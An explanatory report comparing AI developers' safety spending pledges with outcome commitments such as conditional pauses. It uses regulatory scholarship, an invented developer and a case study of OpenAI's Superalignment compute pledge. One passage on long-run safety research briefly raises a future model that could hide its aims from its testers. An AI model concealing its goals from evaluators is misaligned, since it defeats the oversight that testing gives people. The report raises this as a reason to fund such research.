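# Spending pledges and outcome commitments as ways to bind AI developers

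## What the two kinds of promise bind a developer to

A company that develops advanced AI models can make two kinds of public promise about safety. A spending pledge is a promise to put in money, staff, or compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models), such as "We will devote 20% of our compute to safety research". An outcome commitment is a promise about a result, such as "We will release no model unless its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to extract weapons instructions from it". One kind of outcome commitment is the conditional pause, in which the developer promises to stop training or release if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold) before adequate safeguards exist.

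For decades, regulators of food, aircraft and oil rigs have faced a similar choice between telling a firm what to do and setting a result and letting the firm decide how to achieve it. The scholarship on that choice also helps in assessing AI developers' promises, although the fit is imperfect. Three things matter about any such promise: whether the developer can evade it while appearing to keep it, whether an outsider can verify it, and whether keeping it makes anyone safer. A promise can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a developer could spend every promised dollar, with auditors watching, on research that leads nowhere.

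### From budget to harm

Several steps separate a safety budget from a harm that never happens. Suppose the worry is that someone will use an AI model to help build a weapon. The developer sets aside a budget. Researchers use it to study how to recognise dangerous requests. If the research succeeds, engineers turn it into a safeguard, perhaps a second, smaller model that reads each conversation and blocks the bad ones. Testers then measure some property of that safeguard, such as the share of their own attacks that get through. Last comes the thing people actually care about, which is whether anyone gets hurt. The chain runs:

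budget → research → safeguard → measured property → harm

A developer can make a promise about any link in the chain from budget to harm. It can promise 20% of its compute (budget) or a three-year programme on recognising dangerous requests (research). It can promise to put a filter on every model (safeguard), or to let through fewer than 1 in 100 test attacks (measured property). In principle, it can promise that nobody will use its models to kill (harm). Promises near the budget end are easy to keep and fairly easy to check, but a lot can go wrong between the budget and the harm. The research may fail. Engineers may leave a working filter switched off because it annoys customers. Testers may be less inventive than real attackers, and real attackers may use a rival's model instead.

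Regulators face the same problem whenever they decide what a rule should require. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a 2002 workshop at which officials from a dozen US agencies discussed it with academics. In one example, a regulator could require airlines to prevent injuries from crashes, which is the real objective, or require enough engine power for an aircraft to reach cruising altitude quickly, which contributes to that objective. The first, broader rule leaves the airline far more discretion.

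When AI developers promise an "outcome", they mostly promise safeguards, which are in the middle of the chain. This is reasonable because testers can examine the strength of a safeguard today. Participants at the workshop pointed out that nobody can directly measure performance against rare catastrophes, such as a reactor meltdown, so somebody has to predict it. A year without a disaster is very weak evidence that a developer's models won't cause one the next year.

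But the strength of a safeguard is still a proxy for harm, and proxies can fail. Performance-based building standards in New Zealand required houses to be durable and stable but not to keep out rain. Builders met the code with cheaper materials, and as many as tens of thousands of homes rotted, according to a study that Bennear and Coglianese cite in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warn in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that an offshore oil operator can reduce everyday injuries on a platform with little discernible effect on the factors behind explosions and capsizings. An AI developer's figures on routine misuse could similarly improve for years while the risk of a catastrophe stayed the same.

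### Means, performance and management standards

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) separates three types of rule by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the world.

A means standard governs the acting stage. The regulator names a technology or step that the firm must adopt. Coglianese and Lazer call this kind of standard "technology-based", while other writers prefer "design" or "prescriptive". A performance standard governs output. The regulator sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, explain the difference with the common example of car exhausts. A rule that every new car must carry a specific type of catalytic converter is a means standard, and a limit on tailpipe emissions is a performance standard.

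A management standard requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and, under most such standards, follow the plan. American meat and poultry plants have worked under one since the US Department of Agriculture issued new rules in 1996. Each plant must identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point and keep records. Several recent laws on AI developers also set management standards.

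When should a regulator use which? Coglianese and Lazer's answer turns on two conditions, and a third sits underneath them.

The most important condition for a performance standard is measurement. If the regulator can cheaply measure the result, or something that tracks it closely, a performance standard usually beats the alternatives because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. A factory chimney with a continuous monitor is an easy case. For rare disasters, the regulator has to rely on models of what would happen, often built by the firm itself. One workshop participant worried that this invites "legitimate self-delusion", where a firm, without lying, reads its own data in the way that makes its approach look safe.

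Means standards suit industries in which firms are similar and the technology changes little, and they require that someone know the remedy. External corrosion of steel pipelines meets these requirements. Engineers understand the process well, and running a low-voltage current through the pipe prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so American and Canadian regulators require operators to do that. The National Academies say that a regulator who prescribes specific actions needs a good understanding of the hazard, the remedy and the firms' operations, and without it has no grounds for confidence that the actions will work.

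Coglianese and Lazer see the best case for a management standard where the regulator can neither measure the result nor name a remedy that fits every firm. The regulator makes the firm do the analysis because the firm knows its own operations. But checking a plan takes more skill than checking a valve. The US offshore regulator covered more than 2,000 facilities with about 125 inspectors when they worked mainly from checklists. It had to start rethinking its staffing once it also required management systems. A firm may also write a plan and never carry it out. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but it does not require them to carry the plans out, and the plans are confidential.

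Under these conditions, AI looks like a candidate for management standards because its results are hard to measure, systems differ widely in design and use, and the technology changes within months. Coglianese and Crum (2025) reach this conclusion in *Leashes, not guardrails*. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), Coglianese and Crum doubt fixed prescriptions because AI is so varied.

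The argument is weaker for the most severe risks. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to achieve the social goal more easily than the government can, which is plausible for a meat plant. The developer of a highly capable AI model surely knows more than any ministry does, but it may not know how to make the model safe either, and requiring it to write a plan will not supply that knowledge.

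All this advice also rests on thinner evidence than its confident tone suggests. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic empirical studies comparing performance standards with other types, asked colleagues and an international mailing list, and found none. Bennear and Coglianese, writing after 2011, still knew of no systematic comparison between uniform performance standards and means standards applied to the same problem. The conditions above are sensible, but they come from theory and case studies, and nobody has tested them by directly comparing the two kinds of standard.

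Real rules also tend to blur the types. A US court observed that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. A strict standard can blur them too. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90% in 2007, most engine makers had only one available way to comply, so the performance standard temporarily worked like an order to install a particular device. Similarly, an AI developer that promises a very demanding safeguard may in effect be promising to use one specific technique, or to halt if no technique is good enough.

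### The National Academies' grid

The three types give little indication of how much of the problem a rule covers. The chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* in the National Academies' report sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and also by whether they address one contributor to the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). Each cell below pairs an example from the chapter with a rough AI counterpart.

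| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve. AI: put a misuse filter on every model. | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit. AI: let through no more than 1 in 100 test attacks. |
| **Macro** | Establish and run a safety management programme. AI: write a safety framework and follow it. | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. AI: build only safe models. |

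A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the corresponding safeguards. It belongs with the management standards, in the macro-means cell, even when it includes some promises of results.

Public statements about AI often fall in the macro-ends cell, which is the least useful cell for a promise. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI models, gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle for regulators. This is fine as a general aim, but as a promise it commits the developer to nothing that anyone could check before an accident. Montgomery and colleagues report a similar joke at the US Federal Aviation Administration, that "Be safe" is the purest performance standard.

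Liability can help enforce such a command after the fact. The National Academies say this may not be enough, because firms may believe that the accident will never happen and bankruptcy caps what they can lose. They add that later penalties may be unacceptable as the only form of control where the harm could be catastrophic.

### Where AI promises fit badly

A spending pledge is weaker than a means standard, though both concern what the developer does rather than what results. The pipeline regulator who requires an electric current names a specific remedy and has good reason to think it works. A spending pledge fixes an amount but leaves open how it is used. The pipeline equivalent would be a promise to spend a fifth of the maintenance budget on "corrosion", with no mention of how.

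An input can stand in for a result when the relation between the two is known. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator does not need detectors to know a plant's carbon dioxide emissions, because inputs such as fuel predict them accurately enough. No one has a comparable way to predict safety from compute. Two hundred units of compute might produce a safeguard that works, or only papers.

Still, a spending pledge makes most sense early on, when nobody knows the remedy. A developer cannot honestly promise to install an unknown remedy, and it may have no idea how to keep a promise to reach the result, but it can promise to look for a remedy. The pledge makes less sense once a working safeguard exists and the open question is whether the developer will use it.

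The conditional pause also fits the scheme badly, in its case because it combines several types. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead list four ways regulators use performance, one of which is as a trigger that decides which further rules apply to a firm. In a conditional pause, the trigger is a test of what the model can do. If the result crosses the threshold, the developer must stop, which is a prescribed act. It may start again once its safeguards meet some standard, which is itself a performance standard. Mixed rules are fairly common (the National Academies mention required protective equipment that must also pass fire and impact tests), but each part needs its own definition, and a vague definition of any one can make the others ineffective.

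The largest mismatch between the National Academies' definition and a developer's voluntary promise is in who is in charge. Under the definition, a regulator creates a command, monitors compliance and imposes the consequences of a breach. The Academies expressly exclude voluntary guidelines. A developer that makes a voluntary promise writes the command itself and, unless it arranges otherwise, also monitors its own compliance and decides on the consequences.

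### Six questions to put to a promise

Hemenway, whom Montgomery and colleagues cite, divided a performance standard into a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test that shows whether the firm has met it. Add the regulator's jobs, which somebody has to do even when no regulator exists, and six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. What quantity does the developer promise?
2. By when?
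3. Who measures it?
4. Who judges whether the measurement satisfies the promise?
5. What follows a breach?
6. What does the exit clause allow?

An exit clause lets the developer change or suspend the promise, for example if a rival does not do the same. Who measures the results and who judges them are separate questions, because they may be different people. For example, testers can report that 95 of 100 attacks failed, and somebody else decides whether that is "adequate".

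An invented developer, Acme, has 1,000 units of compute this year. It uses 600 to run its models for customers and 400 for training and research. Of those 400, it already uses 90 to test its models and teach them to refuse harmful requests, which it would do anyway because customers expect it.

Acme could make either of two firm-sounding promises. The first is a spending pledge: "We will dedicate 20% of our compute to safety research over the next four years." The second is a conditional pause: "We will stop training any model that can break into well-defended company networks on its own, until adequate safeguards are in place. We may reconsider if a competitor releases a comparable model."

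| Question | 20% pledge | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity? | 20% of "our compute", undefined | Ability to break into networks; safeguards that are "adequate" |
| By when? | "Over four years" | Whenever a model crosses the threshold; no testing schedule |
| Who measures? | Acme's accountants | Acme's testers |
| Who judges? | Acme | Acme |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
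| What does the exit clause allow? | No clause, but nothing stops Acme from dropping the pledge | Reconsideration if a rival releases a "comparable" model |

Most readers would take the pledge to mean 200 units of compute this year. But Acme can say that "our compute" meant only its compute for training and research, which is 400 units, and 20% of that is 80. It already uses 90 units on testing and refusals. If it counts that work as safety research, it has kept its pledge on the day it made it, without reallocating any compute.

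The gap between readings is wider if compute grows. Say Acme's compute doubles every year, from 1,000 units to 2,000, 4,000 and then 8,000, for a total of 15,000 over the four years. A fifth of that is 3,000. If the pledge refers to compute at the time of signing, Acme owes 200 units a year, or 800 in total, which is about 5%. If it refers to a single block of 200 units spread over the period, the share falls to 1.3%. All of these readings fit the sentence Acme published. Acme can also leave all of the spending until year four, by which time the models that the research was supposed to make safe may already be in use.

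Better drafting would fix most of this. Acme could promise 20% of all the compute it uses in each calendar year, publish a list of work that does not count, and let an outside auditor read the usage logs. The pledge would then be hard to evade and fairly easy to verify, but verifying it would not show whether the research had produced a safeguard.

The promise to pause leaves the developer room to choose how and when to test. Suppose Acme tests for the threshold with 100 break-in tasks and sets the line at 50 solved. The model solves 42 with one attempt at each task and no special tools, and 63 with ten attempts and good tools. Both results are accurate, but Acme's testers choose which set-up to run. They also choose when to run it, and if they test only at the end of training, the model may have crossed the line long before.

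Suppose the model does cross the threshold and Acme admits it. Acme's board may still find the safeguards adequate, even though outside attackers get past them in 5 of 100 attempts. If the board instead orders a stop, Acme can move the 250 units the run was using to a different model that has not yet reached the threshold. It will have kept its word and lost some time. If Acme is unwilling to accept even that delay, a rival has probably released a model that Acme can describe as comparable to justify continuing.

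Acme could tighten this promise too by naming the test, the number of attempts, the tools, an outside laboratory to run it and a numerical standard for the safeguards. The developer could still learn to pass the test without achieving the result, as makers of diesel engines did with emissions tests.

The two promises also cost Acme money at different times, which probably matters more than their wording. An honest 20% pledge costs 200 units from the first year, so backsliding begins early and in small amounts. The pause costs almost nothing until a model crosses the threshold. Acme can sign it, perhaps sincerely, and then face the full cost at once, when it owns its most valuable model and its competitors are close behind. A clean record before then is weak evidence about what Acme will do when a model crosses the threshold.

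### Why the measured task crowds out the others

A promise that rewards one measurable thing tends to shift effort away from everything else, even when the developer has no intent to evade it. The classic analysis is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper about how employers should pay workers who have more than one task.

Suppose a worker has two tasks, and how tired the worker gets depends only on the total hours worked. The employer can measure results only on task 1, so pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output on that task. Moving an hour from task 2 to task 1 raises the worker's pay without increasing total effort, so the worker keeps moving hours to task 1. A larger bonus strengthens this incentive.

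Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with teachers. Critics fear that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper shows that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage even when it has a good, objective measure of one task. The case for rewarding easily measured work weakens as the neglected work becomes harder to measure.

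The analogy is loose, because nobody pays an AI developer a bonus for keeping its promises. But the developer does earn credit with customers, staff and governments for what they can see. If they count units of compute, the developer has reason to produce more of them. If they look at a score on a misuse test, it has reason to improve the score, and the risks that the test omits get less attention. Revenue from more capable models is easier to measure than either, and the work of earning it competes for the same researchers and chips.

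The paper also describes two remedies besides flat pay, and they correspond closely to the two kinds of promise. One is to restrict the competing activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it, and that restrictions are common where performance is hard to assess. A conditional pause restricts a developer in this way, because while training of the new model is stopped, working on safeguards is the quickest way to get back to earning money from it. The restriction works only if Acme cannot move its 250 units to another model.

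The other remedy is to divide the tasks between different people, so that those who do the hard-to-measure work have no easily measured work to favour over it. For example, a spending pledge can pay for a safety team with its own staff and compute. This works only if the product teams cannot borrow the safety team's compute when a launch is running late.

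## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the best-known spending pledge in AI. It was setting up a research team called Superalignment to work out how to make AI systems do what people intend even when the systems are much smarter than people, which nobody knew how to do. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

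They also set a goal of solving the core technical problems within those four years, but warned that they might fail. OpenAI therefore promised only an input, at the budget end of the chain, which was reasonable for a problem with no known solution. Ten months later, both leaders had resigned, OpenAI had disbanded the team, and people close to the team were telling reporters that it had never received the promised compute. OpenAI maintains that the promise still stands. Both accounts may be accurate, because the sentence containing the pledge leaves out nearly everything needed to judge whether OpenAI kept it.

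### What the sentence leaves open

The words "secured to date" tie the 20% to what OpenAI had in July 2023. On that wording, chips that it bought in 2024 or 2026 do not enlarge the promise. Many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" from its paraphrase, and Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). (OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead of 2026 is a different quantity altogether.)

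Even the base for the 20%, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, is uncertain, because a company can secure compute by signing a contract long before anyone installs the chips. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Fortune's AI editor Jeremy Kahn (2024) took "secured" to mean available at the time. If OpenAI had also counted contracts for later deliveries, the base could have been several times larger.

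The pledge's wording, "over the next four years", set a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule for supplying the computing power. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". The same source thought OpenAI might even supply 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

OpenAI's announcement is ambiguous about who would receive the compute. Near the top, OpenAI introduces the new team and dedicates the compute "to this effort", which sounds like a promise to the team. Further down, it dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and says it expects many teams to contribute. It also describes Superalignment's research as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse and bias. The page as a whole most naturally means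 that any team could use the compute, but only for the superintelligence problem, which would exclude work such as testing ChatGPT for bias.

Finally, OpenAI named nobody to measure the computing power it provided. Kahn's source said the company never had clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The announcement has no exit clause, and OpenAI set no consequence for breaking the pledge.

### What the team received

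A half-dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team got its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and never had anything close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets. According to these sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

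OpenAI promised the compute over four years but allocated it quarterly, so the safety team had to compete for chips each time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of separating hard-to-measure work from the rest fails under that arrangement, because the team had its own staff but no reliable supply of compute.

It also relied heavily on Sutskever. Kahn's sources said he had been the only member of the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then brought him back after the staff rebelled. Sutskever did not return to work. Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after November, while another said it had been there from the beginning.

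These people were well placed to know what the team had asked for and what it got, but less well placed to know what other teams were spending on alignment. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never used the clause and was changing the paperwork. Still, the only people who could see the compute figures had a financial reason to keep quiet about them. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

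*OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes at length from an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

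The four people may be among Kahn's six, so the two reports may have fewer than ten independent sources between them. The reports also measure the team's share against different totals. Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of "the company's compute", with no date. If OpenAI's capacity had tripled by the time the four people had in mind, 1% to 2% of the new total would be 3% to 6% of the July 2023 total.

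A team given older chips has a larger share of the company's chips than of its computing power. If a company has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are four times as fast, a team with 100 of the old chips has 5% of the chips but only 2% of the computing power. If a pledge does not specify the unit, the company can report whichever figure looks better.

### OpenAI's reply

In a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment and, if so, what steps it was taking. If it did not, they wanted to know what percentage of its compute it was actually giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to give 20% of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI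 Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the promise for safety work across the company, not for one team.

Kwon could have asked every department for its numbers, which the team's researchers could not do, but he gave the senators no figures. He also did not contradict the insiders' claim that Superalignment had received far less than a fifth, so that narrower claim is close to undisputed.

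Kwon's company-wide reading is partly fair, since the 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute. But they were expected to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and Kwon's "AI safety" is a much wider category. It can include the work on current models that OpenAI had listed separately in 2023 and would have done anyway. The invented developer Acme kept its pledge in the same way. Reassigning staff can have a similar effect. Leike said in 2023 that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, so some of the new team's compute may have been compute the old team already had.

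Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. That description is broad enough to cover many kinds of spending. When the magazine asked to meet researchers who worked on existential safety, meaning the risk that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A remark from one confused representative is weak evidence about a research programme, but it casts some doubt on a claim that the 2023 work had merely moved to other teams.

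Altman also restated the promise the day after Kwon's letter. In his post, which appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, he committed OpenAI to "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety efforts across the entire company. Kwon had written of the resources that OpenAI "had secured", but Altman left out that qualification. A reader of the post would reasonably expect a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources, which is a far larger promise.

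### How much compute each reading requires

As a hypothetical illustration of the difference in size, suppose OpenAI's July 2023 capacity provides 1 unit of computing a year and that capacity triples every year. The four years of the pledge would then provide 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, or 40 in total.

| Reading | Owed in year 1 | Owed in year 4 | Total owed | Share of all 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
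| A fifth of all compute, every year | 0.2 | 5.4 | 8 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 base, every year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5% of the July 2023 base, every year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the base for three years, then the other 17% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

The largest total is forty times the smallest. Someone who heard "a fifth of OpenAI's compute" would expect 8 units, but OpenAI can argue from its own wording that it owes 0.2. If OpenAI had contracted for the second year's chips by July 2023, the base would be 3 units and a single block of 20% would be 0.6. Slower growth narrows the gap in shares, as it did for Acme, whose compute only doubled each year.

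How the New Yorker's 1% to 2% compares with the promise depends on the row. The team fell far short under either reading that requires a fifth in the first year. Under the back-loaded reading in the last row, 1% in the first year is exactly on schedule. Even the 5% reading may have been met if the New Yorker's sources were using a later and larger total, since their figure could then amount to 3% to 6% of the July 2023 base. The insiders and OpenAI can both be telling the truth, because the team was severely short of compute by any ordinary standard and OpenAI has not yet broken the weakest reading of its promise.

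Tripling is an assumption, but OpenAI's spending plans point in the same direction. Farrow and Marantz put the value of the promised 20% at potentially more than a billion dollars. In a later letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren counted roughly $1.4 trillion of spending commitments over eight years, including a deal for at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. That averages $175 billion a year, so a billion dollars is about 0.6% of one average year's spending. The comparison doesn't give a growth rate for the four years of the pledge, because it uses money committed rather than chips installed, and much of the spending will come after July 2027. It does show how small a fixed share of OpenAI's 2023 computing power has become relative to the company's plans.

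### What the Musk trial added

A court could have forced OpenAI to make the usage records public. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company, claiming that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves, and a jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026. But ABC News reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

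The testimony closest to the pledge was about teams rather than compute. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team called AGI Readiness, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and Superalignment. Kahn's date for Superalignment's closure, May 2024, is more likely to be right because he reported it as it happened. OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell about the huge amounts of compute needed for AI development. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

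Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, gave some support to the company-wide reading. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that other teams had taken over some of the disbanded teams' research, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) running notes from the courtroom. But the headcount does not show how many chips those people have, or how many of them work on superintelligence. The jury sided with OpenAI in May, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge.

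### The deadline in July 2027

OpenAI has until July 2027 to supply the compute, so as of October 2026 nobody can say that it has broken the literal promise. A developer that expects to grow quickly can also put off a fixed promise until keeping it takes up very little of its computing power. In the illustration, a block of 0.2 units would have taken up all of OpenAI's computers for 73 days in the first year, but takes less than three days in the fourth.

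Kahn's sources say the Superalignment team repeatedly asked for more compute and was refused, so the shortage came from what OpenAI was willing to supply. A sensible schedule might still have started low and risen, because researchers usually try ideas on small models before running large experiments. The team had about 25 people when it closed, and a group of that size would probably have struggled to make good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first month.

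Late delivery would also defeat the purpose of the pledge. OpenAI wanted to solve the problem in four years because it believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Compute delivered in the last few months would meet the wording of the pledge but could do little for a four-year research programme.

The people who understood a promise may also leave before a long deadline arrives, as Sutskever, Leike and Murati have left OpenAI. By July 2027 the team will have been gone for three years, and anyone checking whether OpenAI kept its promise will need an inventory of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and usage logs that separate alignment research from other work. If OpenAI had promised yearly instalments in a stated unit, an outsider with access to the logs could have found a shortfall in July 2024. A larger pledge, such as the proposal that developers spend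 a third of their AI research budgets on safety, would also need to specify yearly instalments and a unit.

It is much harder to judge whether the missing compute would have made anyone safer. In December 2023 the team published a paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but nobody knows whether those would have worked. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge itself had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI got that benefit as soon as researchers believed the promise, but could delay most of the spending.

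### Money paid to outsiders

A promise to pay somebody else is easier to check, because the recipient also has records. OpenAI has pledged $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for independent alignment research. The institute can confirm whether the money has arrived without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had "secured" on a particular date, and OpenAI cannot meet the pledge by relabelling its own staff's work.

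The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that formally controls the company, has announced $1 billion of spending for 2026, only part of it for AI safety. Recipients can confirm each grant, but the Foundation decides which grants to call safety. Counting the whole $1 billion as safety spending is the same kind of mistake as taking the earlier pledge to mean "a fifth of OpenAI's compute". The Foundation's capacity to choose good projects is also new. Musk's lawyer told the jury that it had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants instead of doing AI research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He was arguing for his client, and making grants is normal for a foundation.

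The sums are small compared with the 2023 promise and the Foundation's wealth. If the promised compute was worth a billion dollars, $7.5 million is less than 1% of it. The Foundation's $1 billion is about 0.5% of the $200 billion at which OpenAI's lawyer valued the nonprofit's stake in the company. Outside researchers may also lack things Superalignment had, such as access to unreleased models and the engineers who built them. A cash grant also takes no chips away from a product team before a launch, so a promise of cash is probably much easier for OpenAI to keep.

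## The proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other academics called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, came three months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to one research problem. Bengio and Hinton had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI.

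The wording changed slightly before the journal *Science* published the paper in May 2024. In October 2023, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported, the money was for "ensuring the safety and ethical use of the systems". In the later version it is also for "addressing the above R&D challenges", which include understanding how models reach their decisions, testing them for dangerous abilities, making them behave predictably in new situations and reducing bias. This makes the purpose clearer but hardly narrows the category, because the general phrase about safety and ethical use remains. The publisher's media release, which appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, shortened the request to a third of "their budgets", which for a company like Amazon would be vastly more than a third of its AI research budget.

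Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on improving capabilities, or what models can do. The comparison is loose, because if the whole research budget goes to either safety or capabilities, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. They give no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as a judgment that safety should become a central part of the field.

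Scientists from China and the West made a similar demand in the same month, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, near Oxford. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in both calls, so the two are not independent. These scientists wanted commitments about results as well as spending. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio also wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training and deploying their systems. The *Science* paper calls for "if-then" commitments from companies, which include what this reference calls conditional pauses.

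No major developer has publicly adopted the one-third figure. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it does not specify how much compute should go to safety research, as the economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

### The case for a fixed share

Spending a fixed share of research budgets on safety does not require agreement on what is dangerous. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed an approach that does, for research that AI systems carry out themselves. It would first specify which activities pose severe risks, then set thresholds, and push companies that exceed one to move resources towards safety or wider use of AI. This spares companies spending that may prove unnecessary, but they have no obligation to move resources until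 people agree on the threshold and someone shows that a developer has crossed it. A fixed share takes effect with the next budget, even if the chief executive thinks the worry is overblown.

The early start matters because research takes time. Gan's mathematical model describes a developer dividing its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. In the model, safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later date, so the same knowledge is more useful the earlier it comes.

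A share of the research budget also grows with the budget, whereas OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 was for a fixed amount. If a developer's research budget rises from $3 billion to $9 billion, a one-third share rises from $1 billion to $3 billion without renegotiation.

A spending pledge can also pay for work that no rule about safeguards would require. A developer that must block 99 of every 100 test attacks will improve its filter, but it has much less reason to find out whether a model three generations away could hide its aims from its testers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by researchers at the AI Futures Project, says governments should ideally cap each company's risk, with independent assessors estimating it. It concedes that even this scheme might not give companies enough reason to do long-run safety research, because it rewards them for keeping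 near-term risk low.

If all developers commit the same share of their AI research budgets to safety, the burden on each is proportional to its budget. When two rivals each move a fifth of their capability budgets to safety, both slow down and the leader keeps its lead. This works only among developers that adopt the commitment, and a developer that already spends more on safety has less to move.

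Gan's model gives some support to committing to a share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Among the fixed shares he tested, committing early did only slightly worse than choosing the share after learning how the research works. The exception was safety work that also advances capabilities, so the case for committing early depends heavily on whether anyone can identify such work.

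### What developers spend now

No major developer publishes an audited figure for the share of its R&D budget that goes to safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, but the index assesses policies and practices and doesn't provide comparable budget figures. Part of its evidence comes from a questionnaire, the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), whose stated purpose is to let each company "showcase additional information" about how it manages risk. A company can look good on such a survey without disclosing how much it spends on safety.

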